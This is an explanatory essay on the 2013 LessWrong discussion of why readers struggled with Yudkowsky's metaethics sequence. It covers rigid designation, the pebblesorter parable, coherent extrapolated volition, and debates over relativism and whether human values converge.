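# Why Yudkowsky's Metaethics Sequence Failed to Communicate: The 2013 LessWrong Discussion

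## What the 2008 essays argued and what Hallquist asked in 2013

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, published the metaethics sequence, a series of essays on the blog Overcoming Bias about the meaning of words such as "right" and "should". Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean, whether they can be true and how anyone could know them. Whether one may rob a bank to feed the poor is a question for ethics, while what it would mean for the answer to be "yes" is a question for metaethics. In *What is Metaethics?* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser, who later wrote his own series on the subject, also distinguishes asking what is right from asking what people think is right. Some of Yudkowsky's readers suspected that he had blurred this distinction.

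The essays later moved to LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI, and by 2013 many of its users assumed that readers had not understood the series. On 29 October, Chris Hallquist (2013) asked them why in *Why didn't people (apparently?) understand the metaethics sequence?* The essays had made perfect sense to him, and the comments under them didn't show him what had gone wrong, apart from much argument about whether Yudkowsky counted as a relativist. He was thinking of writing an explanation himself, perhaps a whole series, and wanted to know which points to address. The post drew 231 comments.

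Hallquist thought two things might have set him apart from the average reader. He had a background in academic philosophy, and before the essays he had read "Three Worlds Collide", Yudkowsky's science-fiction story in which humans meet aliens whose morality requires them to eat their own young. The story may well have helped, since it gives readers practice in imagining minds with a different standard from ours. The replies make the philosophy background look like a weaker explanation. Muehlhauser, commenting as lukeprog, already knew the professional vocabulary when he read the essays, and he thought this might be part of why he found Yudkowsky's way of talking confusing. Another commenter, TsviBT, had no difficulty with the essays despite never having heard of the technical term that Hallquist found useful.

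### The theory

Yudkowsky sets out the core of his view in *The Meaning of Right* (2008). The post comes near the end of a long series, and he warns at the top that he accepts no responsibility if readers who start there are confused.

He begins by observing that "should" carries backward from a valued outcome to the acts that bring it about. In his example, a train is bearing down on a child on the tracks, and a switch would stop it. If you should flip the switch, then you should pull the string that flips the switch, and you should press the button that pulls the string. One can also ask why the child should live. Someone might answer that the child could grow up to be a great scientist, and then one can ask why that matters. Eventually the answers reach things that people value for no further reason.

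Next he describes a simple machine that plans in this way. Using a model of its surroundings, the machine searches forward from its available actions and marks every situation it can reach. It also searches backward from situations in which the child lives and marks every situation that leads to one of them. Where the two sets of marks meet, there is a plan, and the machine carries it out. The second mark is the machine's version of "should", and it means only "leads to the child living". On Yudkowsky's account, the human "should" is the same sort of label with an enormously longer meaning, which includes whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, whether the outcome was just, and more than anyone could write down. He calls the whole thing a computation because a brain takes in a situation and returns a verdict, and he thinks people use it all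 day without being able to state it.

Yudkowsky uses an analogy with arithmetic to argue that a claim about such a thing can be true. Suppose you knew no arithmetic, but your brain automatically tagged every group of objects with its remainder after division by five. A group of 17 would look to you like a group of 2, because 17 = 3 × 5 + 2. You would be wrong to think that the objects carried an extra physical ingredient of "two-ness", but right that the group had remainder 2, and anyone who gave it remainder 3 would be wrong. Yudkowsky argues that rightness is also a derived property, and that there are facts about it even though nothing in physics corresponds to it directly.

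Readers argued over the next step, in which Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways an evaluative word can work. "Sexy" can be a function of two things, an observer and a person observed, so that the answer depends on whose taste we plug in. It can also be a function of the person observed alone, with a particular taste already built in. Yudkowsky means "right" in this one-place way. In the two-place version, Right(p, s), p is a person and s a situation, and we must look up what p values to get an answer. The one-place version, Right(s), contains a fixed standard, so we can get an answer without looking up anyone's values.

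Yudkowsky imagines being slipped a pill that makes him want to kill people. On the two-place reading, killing becomes right for him as soon as the pill takes effect. On the one-place reading, killing stays wrong, but something other than morality now controls what he does. Philosophers call a term that keeps its referent across imagined situations a rigid designator, the technical term Hallquist had in mind. The one-place reading lets Yudkowsky say that a change in his own brain would not change what is right, while also saying that only brains like his compute it.

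The standard includes both what he values today and the arguments that would change his mind if he heard them. His present values are therefore an approximation, and he can be mistaken about morality, as whole societies were mistaken about slavery. Without the second part, the theory would leave very little room for moral error. But a standard that stays fixed when his values change, yet includes whatever would persuade him to change them, is much harder to keep in mind than either idea alone.

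Yudkowsky also uses the theory to answer an old puzzle from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who observed that whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, it still seems sensible to ask whether the thing defined really is good. Yudkowsky replies that "good" and "the big computation" refer to the same thing, which nobody can spell out. The question feels open because we can't write out both in full. If we could, it would become "why does A equal A?" He expects none of this to change anyone's ordinary moral opinions, and says that people should return to whatever moral argument they were having before.

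### The pebblesorters

The best-known illustration is *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, a parable Yudkowsky published on 10 August 2008 about a species that cares only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The pebblesorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but they accept heaps of 23 and 29 pebbles. A leader named Biko once declared a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built more of them. Over some centuries, educated opinion turned against these heaps, and the pebblesorters scattered them all. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957, which ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19.

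The correct heaps are the prime ones, though Yudkowsky never uses the word "prime" in the story and leaves the reader to find the pattern. Since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1957 is 19 × 103, the philosopher had in effect shown both sides the factors. A heap of 91 was therefore incorrect all along, contrary to the Heap Relativists, pebblesorter philosophers who hold that opinions about heaps have merely drifted over time and that nothing makes 91 really incorrect. The pebblesorters were arguing about something definite without being able to define it, and Yudkowsky thinks that humans arguing about right and wrong are in the same position.

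Yudkowsky also uses the parable to distinguish understanding from caring. A human can check whether 1957 is prime, agree with the pebblesorters about every heap, and feel no urge to sort pebbles. In a companion essay from the same month, he wrote that a pebblesorter "p-should" split a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19. Humans can accept this as true, and pebblesorters can accept that saving a child is right and carry on sorting. On this account, neither side holds a false belief and the two don't disagree, because "should" and "p-should" are about different things. Yudkowsky added that humans really are better than pebblesorters, and that he was not a moral relativist in the slightest.

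In the story, the pebblesorters are about to build an AI. Most of them see no danger, because they assume any mind clever enough to be a threat would see that a heap of 8 is incorrect. One early commenter thought they had a point. He argued that a superintelligent machine would work out that they were talking about primes, even if they had never noticed it themselves, so if they told it to make correct heaps it would make prime ones. Another reader answered that the commenter could also tell that 8 was incorrect, and asked whether he now planned to devote his life to pebbles. This is a good answer, but it doesn't meet the whole objection, because the commenter had imagined an AI that its builders had already given the goal of making correct heaps. The pebblesorters in the story instead throw algorithms together and trust that intelligence will supply the goal.

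### Why an AI programmer wanted a metaethics

Yudkowsky suspects that a fair number of people who propose a metaethics want it to yield some new and unusual moral conclusion. He says he wanted a metaethics because he was working on Friendly AI, LessWrong's name at the time for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity, and had "to make a physical system outside myself do what's right" (*The Meaning of Right*). If the pebblesorters' optimism were sound, this would be easy, because an intelligent machine would find morality and follow it. On his theory, the machine might find morality and ignore it, as we ignore the pebblesorters' heaps. Its builders therefore have to supply the goal, but they can't write it down.

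His way around this was coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he had written up in 2004. The AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The proposal depends on human values converging under those conditions, and whether they would converge is a separate question from what "right" means. Readers were unsure even how CEV related to the theory. In Hallquist's thread, the commenter Ishaan took Yudkowsky to define "good" as roughly the same thing as human CEV, while TheOtherDave took CEV to be only the most workable approximation to morality yet proposed. Only on TheOtherDave's reading could CEV turn out to be wrong about what is good.

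Much of the later argument depended on four terms, most of which another commenter, Jack, defined in the same thread. Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences state something true or false; someone who rejects it might say that "murder is wrong" works like booing at murder. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and, on the usual definition, true independently of anyone's attitudes. Moral subjectivism is the view that facts about minds make moral claims true or false, while moral relativism is the view that the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group making or judging it. Jack pointed out that the last two are easy to confuse, but that either can hold without the other. If morality were whatever the local law says, it would vary from country to country without being a matter of attitude. It would not vary at all if it were a matter of attitude and everyone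 had the same attitudes.

Yudkowsky is plainly a cognitivist. His position on the other three depends on whether one looks at the standard itself or at why humans have it. The standard is about survival, happiness and fairness, not about what anybody thinks of them. We have this standard rather than the pebblesorters' entirely because of facts about human brains.

### Whether readers really failed to understand

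Hallquist put "apparently" in his title because he was not sure that the series had failed to communicate. He cited the site's own wiki as one piece of evidence that it had. The current wiki page, LessWrong's *Metaethics*, was last edited in February 2025 and still says Yudkowsky worried that the series had failed to convey his central point. His worry doesn't establish how many readers got lost, or where.

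In the 2008 comments on the pebblesorter parable, one reader wrote that he was not quite sure what the story was getting at, and a second admitted that he had missed the prime numbers until the first mentioned them. When LessWrong revisited the old essays in its series *Rerunning the Sequences*, the post on the parable included a one-line summary from the wiki, about a society that doesn't understand its own values. That summary is accurate for half of the parable but leaves out the AI.

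In early 2011 Muehlhauser, who described metaethics as his specialty, wrote on the site that he could not work out Yudkowsky's position. Of the several people who offered to help, one said that, in short, you should maximize your preferences, whatever they are. Another, going through a list of claims that Yudkowsky might or might not accept, said that caring about people's preferences is an important part of morality, but not all of it, and not its source. These two answers are hard to reconcile. Under the first, a man who takes a pill that makes him want to murder should start killing, unless "your preferences" means the ones he had before taking it.

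In another thread, participants debated whether Yudkowsky defined "right" as what people would want after ideal reflection. One argued that he did not, quoting a follow-up essay in which Yudkowsky says that we do not experience morality as the question "What will I decide to do?" Another argued that reflection is part of the theory, quoting the passage in *The Meaning of Right* about the arguments that would sway Yudkowsky. The reader whose claim had started the exchange thought that both quotations supported him. He then complained that two people had corrected him in exactly opposite directions, and one of them replied that the two had said nothing even slightly opposite.

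These were careful readers with the text in front of them, and each could quote passages to support their interpretation. The complication about unheard arguments is the most likely reason they disagreed. Some focused on the fixed standard and others on the arguments that might revise our values, so they came away with different theories.

Still, people with complaints are the ones who start such threads, and a silent majority might have understood the essays well. To find out, an anonymous reader added a poll to Hallquist's thread with the question "Did you understand the metaethics sequence, when you read it?" The result was very different from what Hallquist would have expected given how people talked about the essays, and he wondered whether the talk had come from a loud minority. He also asked whether the poll might be skewed towards people who had understood.

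Moss_Piglet suggested that this might be because many people who misunderstand something don't realize it. Douglas_Knight replied that this missed why Hallquist was surprised, since he had seen many people say that they themselves did not understand. That is a fair account of the surprise, but it doesn't make the poll a reliable measure of understanding. The people who summarized the theory for Muehlhauser in 2011 would presumably have voted yes, even though they had understood it differently from one another. The poll's wording was a smaller problem. Carinthium voted no based on his first reading, though elsewhere in the thread he said the essays had changed his mind.

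The best response to the poll came from Shmi, who asked, "How do you know if you understood it?" and whether there was a set of problems one could use to check. The question scored 21 points, more than all but two of the other comments in the thread, but neither of the two replies to it supplied any problems. TheAncientGeek suggested testing whether you can explain the theory, and reported that several people had tried to explain it to him and given up in confusion. His report is only weak evidence, since he was a persistent critic of the theory and not an easy audience.

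The first few problems in a set for readers would not have been hard to write. One could ask whether killing is right after the pill, and another whether the pebblesorters are mistaken about what is right. The essays settle both, and a reader who got either one wrong would have learned something. Killing is still not right after the pill, and the pebblesorters are not mistaken, since they have no beliefs about what is right that need correcting and just care about something else. A third problem, about whose standard the word "right" picks out when two people have heard every argument and still disagree, is much harder. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky says there is much cause to hope for agreement between people with normally working brains, and leaves the details to other posts. A commenter called buybuydandavis, who had followed the rest well enough to restate it and could honestly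 have voted yes in the poll, wrote in Hallquist's thread that he could not tell whether the standard belonged to each person separately or to humans in general.

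## Readers who heard relativism under another name

The most popular explanation in Hallquist's thread was that Yudkowsky and his readers meant different things by "good". Ishaan's comment making this point scored 38 points, more than any other. Ishaan starts from two claims in the essays that seem to clash. Yudkowsky holds that morality isn't arbitrary and that we can make definite statements about it, but also that there are no universally compelling arguments, ones that would persuade every possible mind. A reader who assumes that any intelligent being must accept an objective truth will think he has to drop one of the claims.

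Ishaan's solution was to examine what "good" stands for, using the example of a paperclipper, an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. In Yudkowsky's usage, the paperclipper does not think paperclips are good, though most people would say it does, because love, pleasure and equality are part of what "good" means, while paperclips are only part of what "paperclippy" means. The machine could agree that killing is immoral and still kill, so there is a truth about what is good, but no argument from that truth would stop the machine.

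In a later reply, Ishaan separated two senses of "good". In the first, it means the single standard humans would agree on. In the second, every agent has its own "good", which covers how that agent thinks everyone should act. A pebblesorter is bad in this second sense if it selfishly hoards resources to build more heaps itself, and good if it wants as many correct heaps as possible, whoever builds them. Ishaan thought that Yudkowsky used the first sense and his confused readers the second, and that they otherwise saw the world in nearly the same way. He compared the dispute to the old question of whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound, and suggested using a separate word for each sense.

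gjm made a similar diagnosis less kindly. To many people, gjm wrote, Yudkowsky seems to define good and bad by what humans in fact value and then to announce, as an objective fact, that misery is bad. That sounds like "moral relativism plus terminological games".

Rob Bensinger couldn't see what was confusing about the sequence, and compared morality to taste in ice cream. He prefers vanilla to chocolate, and he argued that this preference isn't arbitrary, because it has physical causes and he can't will it away. There are facts about it, even though no argument could make every possible mind like vanilla. When another commenter objected that Yudkowsky seemed to be claiming something about humans in general, Bensinger compared morality instead to enjoying ice cream at all, which nearly everyone does.

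This fits both of the claims Ishaan started from, but it fails when tastes change. If Bensinger woke up tomorrow preferring chocolate, he should order chocolate, and he would have nothing to regret. Yudkowsky doesn't think about murder this way. gjm's summary has the same fault, and gjm called the summary "downright misleading" after reading a reply from nshepperd.

### Fixing what "right" refers to

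nshepperd's reply asks us to suppose that humans value cake. We could introduce the word "good" by saying that it means "what humans value". Or we could look at what humans value, find that it is cake, and let "good" mean cake. If we do the latter, cake is good whatever humans value, even though we only picked cake because humans value it. As things stand, "good" and "what humans value" refer to the same thing, but they don't mean the same.

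That makes "good" in the cake example a rigid designator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* credits Saul Kripke with coining the term. The name "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but the description "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because if someone else had invented bifocals, the description would pick out that person and the name would still pick out Franklin. Philosophers call such imagined situations possible worlds. We might use the description to explain to a child who Franklin was, but once the child knows which man we mean, the name no longer depends on the description.

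According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke clarified that a rigid term keeps its object as we use the term, not as the inhabitants of other worlds use it. They may have other names for Franklin or call someone else by his name, but we still use our own words when we talk about their world.

The philosopher Richard Chappell applied this to "right" in 2011, in answer to Muehlhauser's request for help with the essays. He read them as making two separate claims. The first is that "right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where these are things outside the speaker's head, such as people staying alive. The second is that "right" has this meaning because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would after suitable reflection. The speaker's desires determine which standard the word refers to, but play no further part in judging anything. Readers go wrong when they make the desires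 part of the meaning and take "right" to mean "promotes whatever I desire".

If everyone on Earth took a pill like the one Yudkowsky imagined, and so came to enjoy murder and approve of it, would murder be right?

If "good" means "whatever humans value", then murder is right in the imagined world, because the people there value it. But if "good" refers to the particular things we valued before anyone took the pill, murder is still wrong in that world, because taking the pill doesn't change which things the word refers to.

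| | "Good" means what humans value | "Good" means these things, which humans value |
|---|---|---|
| Is murder wrong today? | Yes | Yes |
| Would murder be wrong if everyone had taken the pill? | No | Yes |
| Would people who had taken the pill speak truly, in their own language, if they said "murder is right"? | Yes | Yes |

The two readings differ only in the middle row, so even a careful reader can hold the wrong one for a long time. Ordinary moral arguments almost never involve that case, but it could arise with an AI, because a machine instructed to bring about whatever people value could do so by changing what they value. Chappell considered it a virtue of the theory that nobody can make things right by inducing desires and then satisfying them.

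Chappell imagined a version of himself with a serial killer's desires, called him KillerRichard, and granted that KillerRichard says something true when he says "murder is right", because he uses "right" to refer to a different standard. On this theory, the two speak slightly different languages and are talking past each other. That is harmless when the other speaker is a pebblesorter, but Chappell's doubts about the theory begin with the case where the other speaker is a neighbour.

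Tyrrell McAllister used the same distinction to correct Ishaan's rough equation of "good" with humanity's CEV. McAllister wrote that this wording lets a reader ask whether different things would be good if our CEV were different, and that Yudkowsky wants the answer to be no. McAllister suggested saying "our CEV as it actually is", in this world and right now. The correction scored 3 points. Ishaan's comment, which most readers saw and liked, is ambiguous on the point that the pill example tests.

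In an exchange with Viliam_Bur, nshepperd gave a good example of how the distinction affects what a person does. Someone told to sort pebbles into prime heaps starts by working out some primes, while someone told to do whatever pebblesorters care about starts by finding a pebblesorter and questioning it. Viliam_Bur replied that the human case is less clear-cut, because anyone who set out to do what humanity's CEV recommends would also have to question some humans. He is right, since nobody has the full list of what humans value. But under the fixed reading, the people to question are people as they are now, so someone who had taken the pill would be an unreliable source.

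Jack described the theory as one on which moral sentences are about people's attitudes. Hallquist replied that this is like thinking that, because English speakers' usage determines what "water" means, sentences about water are about English speakers' behaviour. Usage does determine the meaning, but someone who says that water is wet is talking about water. In the same way, our attitudes may determine what "wrong" refers to, but someone who says that murder is wrong is still talking about murder.

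All of this relies on readers sharing a reaction to imagined cases, and at least one reader didn't. In Hallquist's thread, byrnema recalled an essay in the series with the question of whether you would kill babies if it were inherently the right thing to do. Readers were expected to refuse, but byrnema answered that it would then be right, and added, "For whatever reason, I feel like my morality changes under counterfactuals." Hallquist asked whether this was a coherent possibility, or more like imagining that a statement and its negation are both true. byrnema found it easy to imagine, and gave the examples of babies who were going to suffer and baby mosquitoes carrying malaria.

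These examples mostly change the facts about the babies, and a fixed standard can give different verdicts on different facts. But byrnema also claimed to be able to imagine holding the other value itself, and saw no contradiction in it. The essays treat the refusal as evidence about what "good" already means. byrnema didn't have that evidence, so a better definition of the word isn't what a reader like this needs.

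### Realist, subjectivist or relativist

Confusion between the two readings was not the whole trouble, because Jack understood the difference and was still dissatisfied. He called nshepperd's account "an excellent description of the argument" and agreed that much of our moral language behaves like rigid designators, but he objected to calling the result moral realism. It felt to him as though everyone was "playing word games to avoid being moral subjectivists", and he wondered whether LessWrong users had come to dislike the other labels from arguing with theists or from being annoyed by relativists.

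The comparison with water didn't persuade him. He answered that some mathematical function presumably describes everything Hallquist finds funny, just as one describes how atoms behave. He saw no case for counting morality as objective unless we count all concepts as objective.

Jack has a point. If we let "funny" refer rigidly to whatever Hallquist actually finds funny, a joke would stay funny even if he lost his sense of humour, but few people would conclude that humour is objective. The comparison with water shows that a sentence about murder needn't be about attitudes, but not that anything other than our attitudes distinguishes our moral standard from the others we might have had.

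The usual definition of moral realism requires moral facts to be independent of our attitudes, but it doesn't settle whether Yudkowsky's theory is realist. On his theory, murder would still be wrong if a pill changed our attitudes toward it, but if our attitudes had always been different, we would have used the word "wrong" for something else. Hallquist stressed the first point and Jack the second, and neither had misread the theory.

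Douglas_Knight thought the essays were meant to "taboo" the words "realist" and "relativist", which on LessWrong means stating your view without using them. He wrote that readers who were still arguing over the definitions afterward didn't seem to have gotten anything out of the series. He also doubted that philosophers use the terms as consistently as Jack believed, and pointed out that Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, who wrote a standard encyclopedia entry on moral realism, counts subjectivism as a kind of realism. Jack replied that this classification is unusual, but that Sayre-McCord starts from the standard definitions and argues for changing them. Jack wanted anyone on LessWrong who used the words in a non-standard way to do the same.

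Tabooing the labels is sensible advice for two people who already understand the theory. It is a weaker defence of the essays, because Yudkowsky had written in them that he was not a moral relativist in the slightest, so readers could reasonably ask what he thought a relativist was.

The term "rigid designation" also caused confusion. Larks, who had studied philosophy, found the theory much clearer after realizing that it was basically about rigid designation, but then found that Yudkowsky used the term incorrectly. According to Larks, Yudkowsky thought it meant a magic connection between a pattern of sound and an object, so that the sound would refer to that object no matter who made it. komponisto thought Yudkowsky had confused rigid designation with semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

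As Kripke clarified, rigidity is about how one speaker's word applies across imagined situations, and other speakers can still use the same sound for something else. A reader who mistakenly took the term in the sense Larks described would conclude that KillerRichard is misusing the word "right", whereas in Chappell's version he is using his own word correctly. So the term that cleared things up for Hallquist and Larks could have further confused someone who learned it from Yudkowsky.

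TheAncientGeek didn't think rigid designation helped at all. He argued that if what "good" refers to varies with the speaker's mental contents, the view is relativism or subjectivism, and the difference between meaning and reference doesn't matter. nshepperd answered that if relativism is just the statement that people on different planets speak different languages, of course it is true.

nshepperd's answer works well for different planets. "Football" refers to one game in London and another in Dallas, and nobody is a relativist about football. But when an Englishman and a Texan discover that they have been talking about different games, they stop arguing. Two people who disagree about abortion don't stop when they discover that their deepest values differ, and neither of them thinks that the other has been speaking a foreign language.

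### Chappell's objections

Chappell had raised this problem in 2011, in the comment where he explained the theory. He offered his reading as what Yudkowsky probably meant, but he didn't believe the theory himself.

Chappell first objected that the theory rules out a kind of disagreement that exists. In the discussion that followed, he described Bob, who opposes abortion, and Jane, who is in favour of it. No further information would change either one's mind. If each uses "right" for the standard that their own values pick out, they can't be disagreeing about what is right, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I am tall" and the other says "I am not tall". Chappell thought it obvious that Bob and Jane do disagree.

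He also objected that the theory makes people infallible in a strange way. On this theory, I may not know what my fundamental values are, but I can know without examining them that they are right, because they determine what "right" means when I say it. He thought that in an adequately objective theory, preferences wouldn't help determine what moral words refer to.

One commenter, who thought the summary excellent, replied to all three. The commenter argued that no theory can be adequately objective in Chappell's sense, because information about morality exists only in the minds of complex agents such as humans, and many possible minds don't contain it. On this view, people are still fallible because they introspect poorly and can be wrong about what they ultimately value. The same uncertainty about their own values explains why Bob and Jane seem to disagree fundamentally even if they don't.

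The reply about fallibility doesn't answer Chappell's objection. He had already allowed that people can be wrong about what their fundamental values are. He objected that, on Yudkowsky's theory, they couldn't be wrong in thinking those values right, whatever they turn out to be. On objectivity, he answered that if the objective kind of morality is impossible, that is no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to an error theory, which holds that moral claims are false because they assert objective facts that don't exist. He compared saying that morality exists "as a computation" to saying that the tooth fairy exists "as one's mother", when a child who finds out that her mother leaves the coins learns that there is no tooth fairy.

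Others in the 2011 discussion were happy to give up what Chappell wanted to keep. One wrote that if every sane human being shares the moral impulses that matter, then moral arguments will work among humans, and "that's good enough for me". Another would have been content with a powerful AI that followed his values, whether or not they were "right" by some other criterion. These are reasons not to mind the loss, so Chappell could accept them and still hold that the theory gets the meaning of "right" wrong.

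Muehlhauser's reaction is evidence of how much of the trouble was verbal. A few paragraphs in familiar vocabulary let him see what the theory was. He told Chappell, "You're speaking my language, thanks!" and thought he might now be able to go back and make sense of the essays. Once he saw what the theory was, he had doubts about it. He said that two of Chappell's three objections, about infallibility and the role of preferences, were close to what bothered him, and that making moral words rigid looked like a kind of trick, perhaps an unintended one, for keeping their absolute-sounding connotations.

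Jack and Hallquist disagree almost entirely about words. Both accept that human attitudes explain why we have the standard we do, and both would say that murder stays wrong after the pill. If they couldn't use the word "realism", it would be hard to find a question about minds or murder on which they still disagreed. The confusion between the two readings was also verbal, but it deserved more attention than the labels got because it changes the answer about the pill.

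Chappell's disagreement with Yudkowsky is also about a word, but new vocabulary wouldn't end it. Ishaan's suggestion would give Bob and Jane two words, one for the standard that each person's own values pick out and one for a standard that binds them both. They would say that they had been arguing about the second. Yudkowsky can agree if their values, on full reflection, lead to the same standard, since one of them is then mistaken about it. If their values don't, he has to say that they are talking about different standards, and TheAncientGeek's charge of relativism is correct for humans as well as for pebblesorters. Chappell would not be satisfied even in the first case, because he thinks that people can really disagree even when no argument could reconcile them. For everyone else in the dispute, whether the charge of relativism holds depends largely on whether Bob's and Jane's values would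 lead to the same standard.

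## Readers who found an argument missing

Rewording the theory can't settle whether Bob's and Jane's values would lead to the same standard, because that is a question about people. In the second most popular comment in Hallquist's thread, Luke Muehlhauser complained that the essays don't settle it either. He accepted that Yudkowsky had shown how something like moral realism could be true in a world made only of physics. But Yudkowsky also seemed to be saying that something like it *is* true, and Muehlhauser couldn't find the argument for that. One way it could be true, perhaps the one Yudkowsky had in mind, is if people's values would converge strongly once they had better information and enough time to work out their contradictions. Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had asserted this without arguing for it.

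He allowed that he might be misreading them. But two years after Chappell's explanation, he was still looking for the argument.

### Whether human values would converge

Hallquist replied that Yudkowsky would reject the claim about agents in general but accept it about psychologically normal humans, whom Yudkowsky sometimes calls "neurologically intact". Hallquist said the argument was in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, which Yudkowsky published on 24 June 2008, five weeks before *The Meaning of Right*.

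The essay relies on a point about sex and genes that the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides used in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990) to defend the idea of a universal human nature. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles the genes in every generation. If an adaptation needed fifty genes, and nine people in ten carried each one independently of the others, only 0.9⁵⁰ of the population, or about one person in two hundred, would have the full set. An adaptation that worked so rarely could hardly have evolved, so the genes for a complex adaptation have to be nearly universal. People should therefore have the same complex mental machinery, even though they differ genetically in many small ways.

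Yudkowsky also cites Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes telling stories, making promises and sexual jealousy. Anthropologists don't bother to report these traits because nobody would be surprised to find them in a newly discovered tribe.

This is good evidence that humans share a psychology, but much weaker evidence that they would agree about morality. An anthropologist might not report that a tribe had marriage, but would certainly report whom it allowed to marry and what it did to adulterers, and those are the things people argue about. The same capacity for language produces Finnish in one place and Thai in another. Better information might remove the moral differences, but nothing about genes implies that it would.

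Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have written the essay to settle this. According to the wiki summary included when LessWrong reran the essay years later, its lesson is that we wrongly expect all other minds to work like ours, and so make bad predictions about non-human ones. In another essay from that summer, Yudkowsky says there "might" be arguments that would compel any neurologically intact human. His example is the argument he uses to get people to let an AI out of its box, though he says in a footnote that he is kidding.

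Muehlhauser called the appeal to psychological unity "more like a hand-wave", and said he would hand-wave back. He listed nine works from 1999 to 2012 that argue for pessimism about convergence, by writers including David Sobel, Jesse Prinz and Kaj Sotala. He could name only one optimistic philosophical work, by Michael Smith in 1994, though he thought there were probably others. The list shows that Yudkowsky was relying on a disputed claim, though not that values diverge.

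Ishaan thought some of these works missed the point. They show that rational agents need not converge, which Yudkowsky would grant, and only some of them are about humans. Ishaan argued that philosophers can help decide what it means to extrapolate a real animal's values and whether values that aren't biologically ingrained should count. Once that is decided, in Ishaan's view, whether humans converge is an empirical question.

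Ishaan also described convergence as assuming that if a culture that practised torture and human sacrifice had our knowledge and standard of living, its morality would slowly become more like ours without outside pressure, and ours would not become more like theirs. This prediction is definite but would be very hard to test, because cultures that have grown rich and well informed have usually done so while trading with, fighting or being ruled by others who already had moral views. Ishaan guessed that humans probably don't converge completely, but that their values cluster around a single centre.

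Moss_Piglet raised the extreme case of psychopaths, estimating that they make up about 1% of people. There is some evidence that psychopathy is a stable evolutionary strategy and not a malfunction. If so, Yudkowsky can't easily set psychopaths aside as not neurologically intact. The argument from genes doesn't rule out such a strategy. Men and women share nearly all their genes, yet a switch early in development sends them down different paths, and some other switch could in principle do the same for conscience.

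Ishaan asked why anyone would stop at psychopaths, when ordinary people want revenge or care about purity in ways that Ishaan strongly dislikes. Ishaan wasn't confident that these values would disappear on reflection, but took some comfort from the impression that more intelligent people tend to have values closer to Ishaan's own. That impression isn't very reassuring, because people who want revenge presumably also know some intelligent people who agree with them.

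These cases make the meaning of "neurologically intact" important. If the term covers only brains that would end up with the same values as ours, convergence among intact people is true by definition and gives us no information about Bob and Jane. If it covers everyone without a recognizable injury or illness, convergence is a claim about billions of people, and the essays offer little evidence for it.

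Ishaan mentioned another way out, which is to accept that some humans have alien values. Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means would still hold, because those humans would be in the same position as the pebblesorters. But Yudkowsky would then have to say which humans' values the word "right" refers to, and buybuydandavis suspected that he had left this vague on purpose, since it would have been easy to clarify.

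### Whether one person's values cohere

The computer engineer Wei Dai had raised a more basic worry in 2011. As he read Yudkowsky's theory, "right" refers to the morality that a person would have after hearing all the arguments, to whatever extent this extrapolation is coherent. But a typical human's morality might not be coherent at all when extrapolated this way, and then "right" would refer to nothing. Wei Dai thought the theory was wrong because the word should still mean something in that case.

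This could go wrong even if there were only one person on Earth. Suppose Jane would permanently oppose the death penalty if she first heard the argument about wrongful convictions, but permanently support it if she first heard the argument about what murderers deserve. Then the facts about her brain would not determine which answer she "would" reach.

When another commenter asked why it mattered whether "right" had a referent, Wei Dai gave two reasons. If we built an AI to do what is right and "right" referred to nothing, the AI would do nothing. Wei Dai could also tell by introspection that he means something when he says it's right to save a child. The commenter answered the second point by imagining a religious believer who says that God has commanded him to save the child. The believer may be sincere, but that isn't evidence that God exists.

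That answer is a good one, but it doesn't address Wei Dai's main objection. He had pointed out that if human values were incoherent, Yudkowsky's theory would make nonsense of ordinary moral talk, including the claim that it's right to pull a child off the train tracks, though he didn't claim to know that they were. The words "to whatever extent" make this less drastic. Jane's values might settle what to do about the child and leave the death penalty open, in which case "right" would have a definite meaning for some questions and none for others. Yudkowsky could probably accept that, but the essays don't show that human values are even this coherent.

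### komponisto's two equations

komponisto found a different argument missing. In komponisto's view, the sequence has the wrong name, because it defends an ethical theory and never defends the metaethical theory behind it. komponisto wrote the two theories like this:

(1) morality[humans] = CEV[humans]

(2) for all X, morality[X] = CEV[X]

According to komponisto, Yudkowsky argues that human morality is whatever humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) turns out to be, but only implies that the same goes for any kind of being. On that second claim, pebblesorter morality is whatever pebblesorters would want on reflection, which is presumably prime heaps. Komponisto adds that Yudkowsky spends much of his effort denying two things that don't follow from the first claim anyway: that human CEV is also the morality of every other species, and that if someone altered human values tomorrow,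 what we mean by "morality" today would change with them.

The brackets are komponisto's, and komponisto notes that Yudkowsky would just write "morality" for "morality[humans]". In Yudkowsky's usage, pebblesorters have only p-should and no morality of their own, so he has no natural way to state (2). But a reader who accepts (1) will want to know why morality should be the extrapolated values of humans in particular. Claim (2) would at least begin to answer this by making the human case an instance of a general rule. Without it, (1) can look like a definition someone chose because he was human.

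Douglas_Knight saw no problem, and asked what metaethics was for if not to point to an ethical theory. komponisto replied that metaethics is about what it would mean for an ethical theory to be correct and how you would know. komponisto later conceded that part of the complaint was about terminology, and wrote that if you used a theory of art history to derive a theory of physics, you should call the result your physics sequence.

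TheOtherDave thought CEV only approximated morality, and doubted that Yudkowsky believed either equation. TheOtherDave compared this to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Someone can believe that freezing preserves the information in a brain better than burial does without believing that freezing is reliable. komponisto replied that the equations weren't meant to make such fine distinctions.

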